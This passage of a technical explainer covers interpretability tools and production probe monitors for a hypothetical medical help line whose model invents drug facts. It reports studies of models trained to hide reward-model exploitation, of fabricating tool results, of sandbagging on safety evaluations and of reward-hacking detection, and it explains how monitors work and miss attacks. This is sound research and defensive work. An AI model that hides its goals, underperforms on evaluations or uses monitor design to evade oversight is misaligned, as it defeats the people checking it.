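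Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report results as the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation and 1 is perfect. The initial summaries scored 0.3–0.4, and full training raised this to 0.6–0.8. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing one activation per reply would add 500 million tokens a day to the help line's 300 million tokens of replies. An NLA is therefore practical for studying a few hundred bad replies but not for monitoring every reply.

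A verbalizer doesn't need retraining after every small change to the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to models that researchers had since trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalizers' descriptions stated the word at 14–27% of positions.

### How far to trust the descriptions

An NLA can invent facts, just like the model the help line would use it to investigate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs make false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. The false claims are usually related to the text's subject. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often true when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they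 recurred at several nearby tokens. The help line could therefore put more trust in "a question about mixing painkillers" if it appeared at eight tokens in a row than in a single mention of a particular drug.

An engineer can check claims about the text by reading it, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check, and good reconstruction doesn't establish them. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. If the verbalizer wrote "the user is a nurse" whenever a question contained medical abbreviations, the reconstructor could learn to recover those activations accurately even if the model represented nothing about nurses. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests for this by reversing a claim and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets, and points out that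 reconstruction can depend on a claim's wording even when its content is false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions, or translating them into French, made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two models had probably not developed a secret code. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. They also changed the model's behaviour by editing descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was going to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they rewrote the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions and steered the model with the difference. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time, which shows that the activation affected the rhyme. As Šekrst and Geld say of a similar experiment, this doesn't show whether the activation holds a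 belief, an instruction or something else.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a test closer to the help line's problem. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without admitting it. NLA descriptions of the invented passages sometimes contained phrases like "mock license records", which suggest the model represented the result as fake. If this also held for medical facts, the help line could use NLA descriptions to tell apparently deliberate invention from honest confusion. But results on this test varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use it to compare versions of the method.

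They also tested whether an NLA can reveal if a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Performance on this test did not improve after early training or with any of their changes to the method. They cite another study in which NLAs and similar tools were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, and patching is a better way to find out.

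One of their changes did make the descriptions' claims substantially more accurate. For the last 50 training steps, an AI judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague. Longer training also made descriptions less useful on some tests, including one on mental arithmetic, even as reconstruction kept improving. A high fraction of variance explained is therefore not a good reason to choose one NLA over another.

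### Asking about an activation

Engineers often already have a question about a model, such as whether it recognises a drug. An activation oracle takes the model's activations and the question, and answers in words. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training data consist of questions and answers about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and tasks that involve predicting the text just before or after the point where an activation came from. Unlike an NLA, an oracle has no reconstructor to check its answers.

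The wording of a question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, slightly rewording a question changed scores by up to 10%, and one oracle gave a confident but made-up rationale about brand names to explain a reply about electronic locks. They give more weight to a concept that an NLA mentions unprompted than to one that an oracle confirms when asked. An oracle may also fail to report a concept that the activation contains, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes.

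Both kinds of tool may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and base their answers on that. If an oracle reports that the model doubts a drug exists, it may have recovered the drug's odd name and inferred the rest. To test for this, the engineer could give the same question and the plain text to an ordinary copy of the model. If that copy answers just as well, the oracle's answer is weak evidence about what the first model represented.

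### Handing the investigation to agents

Because NLAs and oracles produce text, another AI system can use them without a person reading every description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in how AI systems are graded, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why it did so. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to the model and use whichever tools the experiment allowed. A run counted as a success if the agent's report traced the model's odd habits to these supposed biases. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to show one of the habits, applied the NLA across the reply, found references to "known reward model biases" and wrote its report.

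Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of runs when they had an NLA and in under 3% when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through this model never mentioned the underlying cause, but those trained on a layer just before the midpoint did. When agents could search only the pretraining data, where researchers had planted documents about the biases, ordinary search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

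Agents can also design new tools. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, had coding agents repeatedly rewrite a program that predicts numbers from tables of data, to make it both accurate and easy for a language model to understand from a printed summary. The final experiments used about 70 million tokens. The researchers estimate that three months of a $100 subscription would be enough to replicate the ones that used Claude Code. Other AI agents performed 8–73% better on a data-analysis benchmark with the resulting tools. The tools are small statistical models, so the result doesn't show that the same search would work on the internals of a language model.

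Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI oversight, wants to train a model to answer questions about other models. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes expressing each question as a Python program that changes something about the model under study and measures the result. For example, to test whether a model deliberately underperforms during evaluations, a program would give it the same tasks with and without the label "[SAFETY EVAL]", have another model rate the answers from 0 to 10, and record whether the label lowers the average by more than 1.5 points. The new model would train on the outputs of many such programs, learning to predict some outputs from the others. It would then turn a user's question into a program, find cases that fit, and let the user run the code to check them.

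Steinhardt argues that these training data "can never be wrong", because each answer comes from running a program. The answers do match the program's output, but the program may not measure what it is supposed to. For example, a safety label might make a model more cautious, and a judge might mistake that caution for lack of skill. The plan dates from July 2026, and its central hypothesis, that programs like these can express any well-defined question about oversight, has not yet been tested at scale.

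To choose which replies to check against its drug database, the help line can use a probe, which takes less compute than any of these methods. These methods become useful if the engineer wants to find out why the model invents facts. A sensible order would be to read a few bad replies with a lens or an NLA, form a hypothesis, and test it by patching.

| Question | Method | Compute | Human time | What the output can support |
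|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which heads affect this behaviour? | Attribution patching, then exact patching of the top 100 | About 4 forward passes, then 100 more, per pair of questions | Writing matched questions | A shortlist, then measured effects of single heads on those questions |
| Which features are active here? | SAE with automatic labels | Training about 1.1 billion parameters per layer; little afterwards | Checking labels | A hypothesis about what the model represents |
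| How did the model reach this answer? | Transcoders and an attribution graph | Training transcoders for every layer | A lot for each prompt | A hypothesis about the route, until someone tests it on the original model |
| Which words is the model disposed to produce? | Jacobian lens or J++ lens | Gradients on about 1,000 prompts for each model version; little afterwards | Reading short word lists | Leads about concepts that have a one-token name |
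| What does this activation contain? | NLA | Days on 16 chips for a 27-billion-parameter model; about 500 tokens per activation | Reading descriptions and checking them against the text | Themes to investigate by other means |
| Does this activation contain a particular thing? | Activation oracle | Fine-tuning one copy of the model; a short answer per question | Rewording questions and comparing answers | A lead, weaker if the question suggests the answer |
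| Why does the model behave like this? | An agent with the tools above | Many model calls per run, and many runs | Reviewing reports and repeating key experiments | A proposed cause, with evidence that a person can check |

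## Testing whether a finding holds

The engineer can get a plausible but wrong account from a lens, an NLA or an agent. Suppose the account is that the help line's model invents doses because certain attention heads respond to unfamiliar drug names as they do to familiar ones, and that a probe can detect when this happens. The engineer can test both claims with six checks, listed roughly in order of effort.

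| Check | What the engineer does | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Scores the probe on conversations that it did not train on | The probe memorised its examples |
| Control | Repeats the analysis with random labels, and on a model with random weights | The method reports a finding even where there is nothing to find |
| Intervention | Predicts how the output will change, then alters the activation | The activation contains the information but the model doesn't use it |
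| Specificity | Measures the effect on other tasks | The heads matter for everything the model does |
| Stability | Repeats the analysis with other seeds, samples and wordings | The result depends on an accident of the data or settings |
| Realistic data | Tests on whole replies to real patients | The finding holds only for tidy examples |

### Held-out data and controls

A linear probe on the help line's model has 8,192 weights. If the engineer trains it on 2,000 tokens, it has more weights than examples, so it can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they were assigned at random. Only its score on tokens it wasn't trained on is informative. Those tokens should come from different conversations and preferably concern different drugs.

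A control repeats the analysis on data where there is nothing to find. For example, the engineer could label each drug "real" or "invented" by coin toss. If a probe trained on these labels predicts them in new conversations about the same drugs, it has learned to recognise individual drugs, and it may be predicting the true labels in the same way.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing results with those from a model with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number. An engineer who tests 5,120 attention heads at the 5% significance level should likewise expect about 256 false positives. A simple correction is to divide the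 5% by the number of tests.

Other false findings remain after that correction. In one of the paper's experiments, probes on every layer of the language model BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But probes also did well on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the trained model was not statistically distinguishable from these copies at any layer. The words of a review reveal a lot about its sentiment, and some of that information remains after passing through random layers. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, the trained model did better than the random copies only in its middle layers.

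The comparison gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random models)

If none of 20 random models matches the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If two do, it is 3/21, or about 0.14. For a large model, the engineer can save effort by randomising only one block of layers. A probe that fails this test may still flag invented facts well enough to be useful, but an ordinary text classifier would probably work too.

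### From correlation to cause

An accurate probe shows that an activation contains some information, but not that the model uses it. The information may come directly from the input text. For example, a probe can partly predict a place's latitude and longitude (R² of about 0.45) from the embeddings of its name, before any layer has run. Later layers may ignore what the probe detects, or use something correlated with it. Invented drug names are rarer than real ones, so a probe for "this drug does not exist" could work perfectly in a model that responds only to how rare a name is.

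An intervention can separate these possibilities if the engineer writes down a prediction first. Otherwise, the engineer may treat any change in the output as support. Here, the engineer might predict that copying the heads' activations from a question about ibuprofen into one about a nonexistent drug will raise the score for stating a dose by at least 3 points, relative to "I don't know". Copying them from a question about another nonexistent drug should change almost nothing.

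For a whole circuit, researchers usually report a faithfulness score. They leave the circuit alone and replace the activations of every other component with those from a contrasting prompt. Let m be the score for the original prompt's answer minus the score for the contrasting prompt's answer. *MIB* defines faithfulness as

f = (m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

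Suppose the original question is about ibuprofen and the contrasting one is about a nonexistent drug. In the full model, the score for a dose is 4 points higher than the score for "I don't know". It is 4 points lower when every component is replaced, and 2.4 points higher when only the circuit is left intact. Then f = (2.4 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the difference.

The score can exceed 1. If a circuit omits a head that lowers the lead for giving a dose, the circuit's lead might be 5 points, and f is 9/8, or about 1.13. A score above 1 is good if the aim is to find the parts that promote the answer, but bad if the aim is to describe what the full model does. *MIB* therefore measures f at ten circuit sizes and reports two numbers. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against size, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model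 distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. For example, if f is 0 with no connections, 0.8 with 20% of them, 1.1 with half and 1 with all, joining the points with straight lines gives a CPR of 0.89 and a CMD of 0.17.

### Specificity and stability

A circuit can be faithful and still not be very specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They found each task's circuit using 1,000 examples, set its activations to zero, and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. The circuits did matter for most tasks, since zeroing them lowered accuracy more than zeroing a random set of components of the same size and type.

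When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLPs, zeroing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as zeroing the task's own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one discovery method and 5.4 with another. Circuits for different tasks shared many components, mostly MLPs. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their task, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied more between examples. Neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples typically made up only about 4% of each example's circuit, compared with 78–89% for heads and MLPs. If the engineer disables a circuit for invented doses, the help line should also check that the model still gives correct doses.

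Li and Subramani found that the discovery method affected the resulting circuit more than the task did. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

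Even a single method finds different circuits when the data changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) used bootstrap resampling, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the original examples, with repeats allowed. They repeated the circuit search on 100 of these datasets for each of several small models and tasks. The average overlap between circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have about this overlap if they shared 72. The overlap was higher, about 0.8, when they paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones of the same kind instead. Bootstrap resampling may have produced lower overlap because each sample contains only about 63% of the original examples. Changing the analysis settings while keeping the data fixed sometimes reduced the overlap to below 0.1.

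Part of this variation comes from the model. In GPT-2, the exact effect of a connection varied between inputs by about half its average size. The rest comes from shortcuts such as attribution patching, whose estimates often varied by more than their average. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. At that threshold, two circuits of 100 connections would need to share about 89 of them.

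### Many explanations for one behaviour

More data can reduce noise, but it can't resolve cases where several explanations all meet the field's own criteria for correctness. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* looked for such cases in networks so small that the researchers could test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. They found 85 circuits that did this perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 valid interpretations per circuit. One interpretation might be "either input but not both", and another "the first without the second, or the second without the first". When they instead started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for matches, they found 159 perfect ones, including some for each algorithm.

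The problem grew with network size. Networks with two neurons per hidden layer had a median of 38 circuit interpretations, and those with five had 910,000. The problem shrank when a network had to learn several tasks at once, but adding tasks beyond four didn't measurably reduce it further. Language models learn far more tasks than that, so we can't infer from these counts how many explanations a language model's behaviour has. But the researchers argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should have to show why.

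Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always help, because two can be equally simple, as with the two attention heads that could each make the model state an invented dose limit. Further interventions can distinguish between them. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a network copies its input to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either contains 1. If the input is 1 and the researcher sets A to 0, the network still outputs 1 because of B, but the explanation that includes only A predicts 0. Only the explanation that includes both matches the network's output in all such tests.

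An explanation that mentions only A is good enough for predicting the output but not for preventing it, so whether the omission matters depends on the decision.

The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify which behaviour and inputs they are explaining and which kinds of explanation they considered. They would then report how much error remains in the best explanation, how much it varies between samples and settings, and how it compares with results from randomised models. If several explanations fit equally well, they would report all of them. The main fix for probes and SAEs, where many models can fit the same data, is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, while for circuits it is to try more interventions. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. It also points out that many of the fixes so far, such as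 random baselines, have been statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time, in answer to the objection that better methods will solve these problems.

### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks apply some of these checks to methods, so the engineer can choose a method that has performed well. *MIB* has one track for finding circuits and one for finding where a model stores a particular variable. It covers four tasks, including arithmetic and science questions, and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

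In the circuit track, random circuits had a CMD of about 0.7. The best method overall, a version of attribution patching that averages gradients at several points between the two prompts, scored between 0.00 and 0.22. *MIB* also includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit. Exact patching ranked that circuit's connections worse than chance (AUC 0.28), while the best approximate method reached 0.81. This may be because exact patching is slow, so *MIB* ran it on fewer examples. Exact patching also tests each connection separately and can miss effects that depend on several at once.

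The best method in the variable track learned directions using the proposed algorithm as a guide. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons, in line with AxBench's results on steering. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on *MIB*. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects improved the circuit scores. Non-linear methods substantially improved the variable scores, but a sufficiently flexible mapping can match an algorithm even to a random network, so those gains need to be checked against a random network. The variable track also leaves out examples that the model gets wrong, which limits its use for the help line.

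*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored over 200 SAEs on eight measures, including how well they reconstruct activations and how cleanly they separate related concepts. SAEs that were better at reconstruction were not reliably better at separating concepts. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail, reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other SAEs but separated concepts best. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures into one score, because users' needs differ.

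Chanin (2026), who also worked on *SAEBench*, later found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that some of the measures are unreliable. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. One measure tests whether removing a concept's features leaves other concepts unaffected, and at one setting its standard deviation was 23% of its average. At some settings, scores on that measure and a related one got worse as the SAE received more training. Chanin also trained 12 SAEs in four similar variants, and only 7 of 34 scores could reliably distinguish the variants. Four of those seven were basic reconstruction scores. The most reliable of the other tests uses 113 datasets, while its original version used 5.

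Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from known features. On this data, one type of SAE improved its reconstruction by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the true features.

| Benchmark | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| *MIB*, circuits | The method finds components that reproduce the model's behaviour on similar prompts | Whether other circuits would do as well, and whether this one affects other tasks |
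| *MIB*, variables | Swapping these features changes correct answers as the algorithm predicts | Whether another algorithm fits too, and why the model makes mistakes |
| *SAEBench* | One SAE beats another on a particular measure, if the gap exceeds the noise | Whether it has a feature for invented drug interactions |
| *SynthSAEBench* | The SAE recovers known features when features really are directions | Whether it does so in a real model |

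### Realistic data and sample size

None of these benchmarks contains 300-token replies to worried patients, so the help line has to do the last check itself. Suppose pharmacists read about 200,000 real replies to find 200 bad ones, and an improved probe catches 180 of them. Its measured recall is 90%. The standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021

and the 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on each side, or about 86% to 94%. With 1,000 bad replies a day, the probe could therefore be missing anywhere from 60 to 140. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many bad replies, so the pharmacists would have to read about 800,000.

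The calculation assumes that the 200 cases are independent. If 50 of them repeat the same false claim about ibuprofen, the probe will probably catch all of those or none, so the true uncertainty is larger than the interval indicates. The interval also applies only to replies like the ones in the sample. If the engineer saves time by asking the model about made-up drugs, the interval may not hold for replies about real ones.

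When a test finds no failures, the square-root formula gives an error of zero, which is wrong. Instead, we can find the highest failure rate that would still produce no failures at least 5% of the time. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this limit.

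The help line's current model gives 1 bad reply in 1,000, so it would pass a 300-reply test 74% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a new model's rate is below 1 in 1,000, the help line needs about 3,000 replies with no invented facts, or about 30,000 to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

### Finding a problem and ruling one out

One confirmed example shows that a model can invent a dose, but showing that it never does would require evidence about every possible question. With interpretability, an engineer who understood the mechanism could avoid trying every question, though a search of the model's internals can also miss things. For example, *MIB* looked for the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition and found little sign of it. The models may not use that step, or they may store it in a form that the methods can't detect.

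Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued in a 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that finding no sign of deception in a model is weak evidence that there is none, because current tools miss an unknown share of what the model represents. He still recommends using the tools as one of several layers of defence, because tests of behaviour are unreliable too.

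Orgad and colleagues doubt that black-box behavioural tests alone can rule out hidden backdoors. They also argue that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because it concerns what a model is optimising for. Leo Gao's case for understanding networks completely suggests another reply, that tools which miss things are a reason to seek deeper understanding. Nanda could accept much of this, since interpretability may be necessary for ruling out deception but still be far from sufficient in its present state.

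A clean result is more reassuring the more often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. The auditor's method finds such goals 15% of the time when they exist, about as often as Anthropic's agents succeeded with an NLA, and never raises a false alarm. A positive result would prove that the model has a hidden goal, but one clean run only lowers the chance to (0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9), or 8.6%.

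Twenty independent clean runs would bring it down to about 0.4%. But runs of the same tool are rarely independent, because they tend to miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model never mentioned the cause of its odd behaviour. An auditor who used only that layer would learn almost nothing from clean runs, however many there were.

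## Running a probe as a monitor in production

A probe that passes these checks can become a monitor, a detector that runs on everything the model writes and triggers an action when its score is high. Probes suit this job because they need very little computation. The model has already produced the activations, so a probe on one layer adds only 8,192 multiplications per token to the model's roughly 70 billion. Using a second model of similar size to read every reply could double the help line's computing costs.

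Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic built one into the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Japanese technology company Rakuten uses probes to find personal data in messages. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when AI agents cheat on the tests used to grade them.

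The steps are much the same in each case. The engineer defines the target, labels examples, chooses a layer and a way to combine token scores, trains the probe, sets a threshold and decides what happens when the probe flags something. Once the monitor is running, the engineer has to watch for changes in the data and retrain the probe whenever the model changes.

### Target and training data

The target has to be something two labellers would usually agree on. Obeso and colleagues chose invented names, dates and citations because these have clear boundaries in the text and a detector can flag them as they appear, whereas a false claim may only become clear at the end of a sentence. But an invented interaction between two real drugs contains no invented name, so the help line would have to label such cases itself, perhaps by marking the words that state the interaction.

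Training a probe also takes far more bad examples than ordinary replies provide. Obeso and colleagues wrote over 20,000 prompts on subjects such as biographies and court cases, and asked for as many specific details as possible, which gave the models many chances to invent something. An AI model then labelled the answers. To test this labeller, they inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labeller found 81% of the errors but also marked 15.8% of the unchanged items as invented.

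That false alarm rate would make a dataset of ordinary help-line replies unusable. Among 1,000 replies with 12 names, dates or doses each, about one would include an invented fact, but the labeller would mark about 1,900 real items as invented. The help line should therefore use automatic labels only on text with many invented facts, or have a pharmacist confirm every item the labeller marks.

The good examples should include some difficult cases. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) included harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a famous data breach happened. For the help line, the difficult cases might be correct statements about rare drugs with unfamiliar names. Without them, the probe could learn to flag anything unusual.

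### The probe and its loss

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe logistic regression on one layer's activations as the baseline approach. For an activation h, the probe's score is

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function. The label y is 1 for an invented item and 0 for a real one. Training chooses w and b to minimise the average of

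loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The example probe gave the activation (2, 1, −1) a score of 0.88. If the item is invented, the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If it is real, the loss is −ln 0.12, or about 2.13, because confident mistakes produce a large loss. Each training step changes the weights by a small multiple of (y − p) × h. With a multiple of 0.1 and a label of 0, the weights go from (1.5, 0.5, −0.5) to about (1.32, 0.41, −0.41) and the constant from −2 to about −2.09, which lowers the activation's score to 0.80.

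This loss assumes that each token has an accurate label, but a label often covers a longer stretch of text. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong. Suppose three tokens of an invented date score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Treating all three as errors gives a total loss of about 4.0, even though the probe has found the false part. Obeso and colleagues therefore gradually switched during training to a loss that uses only the highest score in each item. In this example, that loss is 0.11.

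Anthropic had labels only for entire exchanges, each consisting of a user's messages and the model's answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that an ordinary loss would therefore penalise the probe for giving a low score to the harmless beginning of an exchange that later becomes harmful. They first average the raw scores (w · h + b, before the sigmoid) over 16 tokens, which stops one stray token from raising an alarm. They then weight the loss at each position by e raised to the averaged score, divided by the sum of these values across the exchange. If the averaged scores are −3, −3 and 2, the third position gets 99% of the weight. For a harmful exchange, this weighting reduces the average loss from 2.07 to 0.17. For a harmless one, the false alarm at the third position dominates the loss, which is appropriate because one flag is enough to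 stop the answer.

Which layer to read has to be decided by experiment, and published systems differ. Obeso and colleagues read a layer 95% of the way through the model, Kramár and colleagues read one near the middle, and Cunningham and colleagues read all of them. In Anthropic's tests, using fewer layers consistently made the probe worse. Reading all 80 layers of the help line's model would take 655,360 multiplications per token, about 100,000 times fewer than the model itself uses. However, it is harder to get activations out of a fast serving engine for all 80 layers than for one.

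Obeso and colleagues also tried a probe that makes small trainable changes to the model's earlier layers, a technique called LoRA. On long answers to general questions, its AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the linear probe. Unlike a linear probe, it can change what the model writes, so they penalized changes to the model's predictions. The linear probe is probably the better choice for a medical service, because avoiding that risk matters more than a 0.03 gain in AUC.

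### Combining scores, and long inputs

A probe scores each token, but the help line has to make a decision about the whole reply. Suppose most tokens in two 300-token replies have a raw score of −1. One reply contains an invented interaction, and six consecutive tokens in it score 4. The other is entirely correct, but one token scores 4.

| Method | Reply with the invented interaction | Correct reply with a stray token |
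|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −0.90 | −0.98 |
| Highest token | 4 | 4 |
| Highest average of 10 consecutive tokens | 2 | −0.5 |

Only the last method separates the two replies clearly. Averaging the scores of all tokens dilutes the signal, especially in longer text. Taking the maximum lets one stray high score decide the result. If 1 token in 10,000 has a stray high score, a 300-token reply has a 3% chance of containing one, but a prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain about 90.

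Kramár and colleagues encountered both problems. They trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens in length, made by surrounding a request with large amounts of code. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token in the average, did almost as badly as a probe that weights all tokens equally. Their preferred design calculates learned weighted averages within windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest one.

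| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest weighted average of 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% |

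Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. Switching from the plain average to the best design lowered the overall error by 3.9 percentage points, while training from 100 random starting points and keeping the best result typically lowered it by only 0.3.

A help-line conversation won't reach 900,000 tokens, but the plain average fails even at 300 tokens in the example above. Rakuten's system uses a simpler precaution, cutting messages into overlapping sections of 128 tokens. According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, this also helps because activations grow as the text gets longer, which can cause a probe to make errors.

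### Setting the threshold

The threshold affects how many mistakes of each kind the monitor makes, so it should reflect how serious each kind is. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on data they hadn't trained on. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. Suppose a strict threshold flags 0.5% of ordinary prompts, misses 10% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless security questions. Its weighted error is (50 × 0.5 + 5 × 10 + 2 × 10) / 57, or 1.7%. A looser threshold that flags 2% of ordinary prompts, misses 4% of attacks and flags 20% of harmless security questions has a weighted error of 2.8%. This method would therefore choose the strict threshold, even though it misses more than twice as many attacks.

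On this measure, the preferred Gemini probe had a test error of 2.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify each request, had a test error of 2.0% at over 10,000 times the cost. Every method tested missed some attacks that used publicly known ways around a model's safeguards, and most methods missed more than 1% of them.

The help line might give misses more weight than false alarms, since a missed dose error can injure someone. A simpler approach is to start from the number of false alarms it can handle. To flag 1% of correct replies, the engineer could score 10,000 replies that pharmacists have found to be correct and set the threshold so that only the 100 highest scores exceed it, allowing some margin for sampling error.

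The chance that a reply is bad depends on how common bad replies are, as well as on the probe's score. If half of the training replies were bad, a score of 0.9 might correctly indicate a 90% chance for that mixture, or odds of 9 to 1. Among real replies, where only 1 in 1,000 is bad, the same score gives odds of 9 to 999, or a chance of about 0.9%.

### A second checker

Suppose an improved probe catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, which is well beyond what Obeso and colleagues achieved on medical text. It would still flag 10,890 replies a day, and only 8.3% of those flags would be right, because good replies outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1. Catching every bad reply at the same false alarm rate would raise precision only to 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% while still catching 90% of bad replies would raise it to 47%.

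The help line can instead pass flagged replies to a slower checker, such as a language model that looks up each claim in the drug database. Suppose this checker catches 95% of bad replies and wrongly flags 2% of good ones.

| | Bad replies | Good replies | Total flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All replies in a day | 1,000 | 999,000 | | |
| Flagged by the probe | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8.3% |
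| Flagged by both | 855 | about 200 | about 1,055 | 81% |

The two stages together catch 85.5% of bad replies. At one minute per flag, clinicians would need just over two eight-hour shifts a day to read the remaining flags, compared with almost 23 for the probe's flags alone. The slow checker runs on only 1.1% of replies. If it ran on all of them without the probe, it would catch 95% of bad replies, but it would raise 20,930 flags, of which only 4.5% would be correct.

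The calculation assumes that the probe and the checker make independent mistakes, so the checker has the same error rates on flagged replies as on others. In practice, both may wrongly flag a correct statement about an obscure drug. If the checker also flagged 10% of the good replies that the probe had wrongly flagged, clinicians would get 1,854 flags a day, of which 46% would be right. The engineer should therefore measure the checker's error rates on replies that the probe has flagged.

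Anthropic's new system works in a similar way. A linear probe reads every exchange, and exchanges with high scores go to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on real traffic during December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges sent on led to a flag. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that read everything. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which had no probe and used separate classifiers to read the text. That version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

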